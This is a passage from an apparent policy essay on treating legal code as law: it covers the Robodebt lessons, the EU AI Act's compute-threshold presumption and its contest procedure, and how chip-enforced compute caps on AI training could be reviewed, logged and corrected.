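The tribunal reforms went furthest. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, which then have three months to report what they have done. The tribunal can publish important rulings without naming the people involved, and a special panel can give guidance that other members must consider. These changes address the department's tactic of losing cases quietly, but nothing guarantees that an agency will fix the problem it reports on.

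Progress on automation itself has been slower. Amendments to Australia's Privacy Act that begin on 10 December 2026 require organisations to disclose when computer programs make certain significant decisions, but not how the programs work. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions. In September an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, require a way for people to override high-risk systems, and create a public register of the systems in use.

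Carney thinks reforms that rely on individual appeals are still too slow for systems of this size. He wants complete transparency about algorithms in welfare, including a right to see the code, even if the government has to build its own software instead of buying it. For AI rules in hardware, publishing all the code would also have a drawback, because developers could study it for gaps. Keeping it secret would be worse, because developers couldn't plan for a rule they can't read and outsiders couldn't find errors that block lawful work. The rule can be public even if the data about each model stay confidential.

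### Which version should prevail?

If a law has an official encoding, there must be a rule for what happens when the two disagree. The 2020 OECD paper by Mohun and Roberts did not settle this, or how governments should manage different versions of the code and correct errors in it. But its principles include traceability and appealability, so that people can trace a result back to its source and contest it.

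Take the earlier example of a developer who uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Suppose that the statute requires a report above 10^26 and clearly covers both stages, but the official code counts only pretraining. The answer depends on which version prevails:

| Arrangement | Does the developer have to report? | How the mistake gets corrected |
|---|---|---|
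| The text prevails | yes | the agency changes the code |
| The official code prevails | no | the legislature or another authorised body amends the code |
| The code creates a rebuttable presumption | not at first, but yes once the regulator proves the mistake | a ruling in this case, followed by a change to the code |

The best argument for letting the text prevail is that people can correct its application without changing the rule. A court can consider the law's purpose, read it with other statutes, and deal with cases nobody foresaw. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the COHUBICOL project, Diver uses the term legality for this ability to interpret and contest a rule as well as obey it. He contrasts it with legalism, which treats rules as commands that people simply follow. Self-executing code tends towards legalism because it acts before anyone has interpreted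 the rule.

Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes reached a similar position in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021). They saw uses for coded models of the law but concluded that these models should be treated as interpretations of legislation, not as legislation itself. Even a government department's interpretation can be wrong. Treating code as interpretation also fits the results of the coding experiments, in which people who encoded the same provisions separately often made different choices.

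The weakness of this arrangement is that most people use the code and never read the text. A developer that follows the official program could later discover that it has broken the law. A good-faith defence would help, and a similar rule could have helped Mr Pintarich. The developer would not be penalised for relying on the official code before the agency announced a correction, but would have to follow the text from then on.

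Giving the official code final authority would remove that uncertainty. Everyone could run the same program before acting and know the result, without paying a lawyer. Different regulators would apply the same statute in the same way. Drafters would also have to settle questions they might otherwise leave to the courts, such as how to count reinforcement learning. The case is strongest for an agreement between rival states that don't accept a common court. They might prefer a program that both sides had tested to a treaty text that each would interpret in its own favour.

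But under this arrangement the code is the rule, so an encoding error becomes a proxy error that only the lawmaker can correct. In New Zealand's sample rebate code, one line set a variable to false for every retirement village resident. If that code had been binding, none of those residents would have qualified, even though the Act said otherwise. Legislators would also be voting on rules that most of them couldn't read. And the meaning of a program depends partly on the compiler and the machine. The team that reconstructed France's tax language, for example, had to work out how blank boxes behaved.

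A rebuttable presumption falls between these two positions. The code's answer takes effect immediately, which keeps the speed of a numerical test, but the affected party can overturn it with evidence. Its fairness depends on who has to produce the evidence, how strong that evidence must be, and what happens while the dispute continues. Robodebt worked like a presumption but had no legal basis. It also put the burden of proof on people who might no longer have their payslips, and relied on a test that was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings.

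### How the EU's presumption works

The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is a working example of a presumption that the law does authorise. A model above it counts as having systemic risk because the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The guidelines describe how a provider can contest this:

1. The provider notifies the European Commission and can attach its arguments to the notification.
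2. It supplies what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size and training data.
3. The Commission considers the evidence, including how far the model is above the threshold.
4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision. The provider can respond and see its file before the decision becomes final.
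5. The Commission gives reasons for accepting or rejecting the arguments.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This standard is demanding but easier to justify than the burden in Robodebt, because the provider trained the model and can test it, while the Commission starts with little more than a number. Welfare recipients, by contrast, often faced an agency with far more records and staff than they had.

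What a provider has to prove depends on when it notifies the Commission, because the Commission judges high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at that time. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations might succeed if several rivals had recently released much stronger models, and fail with the same scores a year earlier. Software could store the Commission's latest decision, but couldn't work it out from the compute total.

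A provider also can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by promising safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than as proof that it doesn't exist. Strong filters against misuse, for example, wouldn't change a model's classification, but the provider could count them towards its duty to reduce the risk.

The provider's duties continue during the dispute. Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on 1 June. The duties end only when the provider learns of that decision, so for three months it has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, so the provider gains nothing by delaying. The procedure sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, which could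 be expensive for a small company with a good case.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, in which case the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

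The separate threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models is looser, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. The Commission also set this threshold itself rather than taking it from the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore argue that the criterion itself is mistaken, which would be much harder if the legislature had chosen the number.

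### When a chip acts before any hearing

The EU can keep its presumption in force during a dispute without much harm, because the provider can go on training the model. A guarantee processor with a compute cap would stop the training run, so the code would prevail until a court or another reviewer acted, even if the legal text prevailed in the end.

Governments have adopted or proposed very different rules for the period before a final ruling:

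| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Position during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | the person with the alleged debt | the department could pursue the debt |
| Royal commission's recommendation | the agency, under ordinary law | recovery stops unless a law expressly allows it |
| EU systemic-risk presumption | the provider | extra duties apply, but training can continue |
| Automatic cap in a chip | probably the developer | the run stops |

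Which rule makes sense depends on how much harm an error does and how easily it can be undone. As the Ombudsman noted, losing a benefit payment can be catastrophic for someone already below the poverty line. A refund years later comes too late to cover the rent that was due. A developer can usually save a checkpoint and resume a blocked run later. However, 50,000 idle accelerators at $2 an hour each cost $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million over a two-week appeal. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips for other work, and larger if a rival released its model first.

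The harm from wrongly permitting a training run is harder to estimate. The run may finish before a court hears the case. A fine doesn't eliminate the resulting model, and an order to delete the weights doesn't either if someone has copied them. But most runs just above a numerical threshold probably do no serious harm, because the threshold is only a proxy for danger.

A simple rule compares the two expected costs, with *p* as the chance that the run really breaks the law:

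```
block if
    p × harm of a wrongful permission
        > (1 - p) × cost of a wrongful block
```

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flagged run is unlawful. If a wrongful block costs $34 million, blocking is worthwhile only if wrongful permission would do more than about $300 million of harm. If a reviewer could decide within two days, a wrongful block would cost only $4.8 million, and the threshold would fall to about $43 million. Fast review therefore reduces the damage from errors and makes automatic blocking reasonable in more cases. The calculation can't settle how much harm a model might do, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether to block by default.

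Known encoding errors would make blocking less attractive. In the earlier example of a developer who published its synthetic data, the legal total was 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but a raw counter read 1.28 × 10^25. If a government turned the EU's threshold into a hard cap and used that counter, the chips would stop this developer's lawful run and those of every other developer who saved memory in the same way. Fixing such an error requires correcting the program as well as permitting one company to continue.

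### Making the choice work in practice

A precedence clause can state that the legal text prevails over the code, but it would be almost useless for a chip that accepts new code only when enough governments have signed it. A developer could win its case and remain blocked because a rival government would not sign the new code. The agreement should therefore give a review panel its own key, which could unblock a particular run without changing the general rule. The panel would be an obvious target for bribery and hacking, so each use of the key should leave a public record.

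The clause also needs a deadline for the panel and a default outcome if the panel misses it. For example, it could require the developer to obey a block for up to seven days, then let the run proceed unless the panel had confirmed the block. This would protect developers from a panel that never answered, but a government that controlled the panel could easily let its own companies through by having the panel not respond. If the parties were more worried about allowing unlawful runs than about blocking lawful ones, they could keep the block in place after the deadline and compensate developers for lawful runs it had stopped.

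Decision logs are less controversial. Each entry should record the facts the program used and their sources, the versions of the code and the legal text, and the result. In Robodebt, the department hadn't labelled the tribunal cases that involved averaging, so staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of income. Carney reports that this took vast resources, and that nobody could do the same for the internal reviews. With a log, an agency that discovered an error could find everyone affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

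Shared test cases would catch many errors before deployment. Lawmakers could publish examples with agreed answers, such as the worker who earns A$26,000 in half a year, or the job seeker whose payment an official decides not to cancel. For AI rules, the cases should include a developer who fine-tunes another company's model past the threshold. When a court settles a new question, the agency could add that case to the set and retest every official program. Retesting would also have exposed the missed Australian amendment if somebody had written a new test for "may". Test cases can't cover situations nobody has imagined, so they would reduce the number of disputes, but a procedure for resolving them would still be needed.

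People should decide the other cases, where the program lacks a fact or the text is unclear. Welfare agencies find this expensive. If an official spent an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly debts, the work would occupy about 570 full-time staff. Frontier training runs are far rarer. The earlier projection was for roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027. People could realistically review each of them by hand, so there is much less reason to treat a program's result as final.

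The review can also start before a run reaches the limit. A run of 10^26 operations on 50,000 accelerators takes about 58 days. If the meter alerted the reviewers at 75% of the limit, they would have about two weeks to examine the count and hear the developer before the chips had to act. A developer could shorten the run by adding chips, so the rule would need to set the warning by time remaining as well as by percentage.

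Human involvement helps only if the person can decide the disputed question. In Australia's benefit cancellations, an official considered every case and recorded whether there was a reasonable excuse, but the system never prompted the official to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. A reviewer who could only confirm that a counter showed more than 10^26 operations would be similarly limited. To correct the code's result, the reviewer would also need to be able to decide whether the law counts those operations and, if it doesn't, allow the run to proceed.
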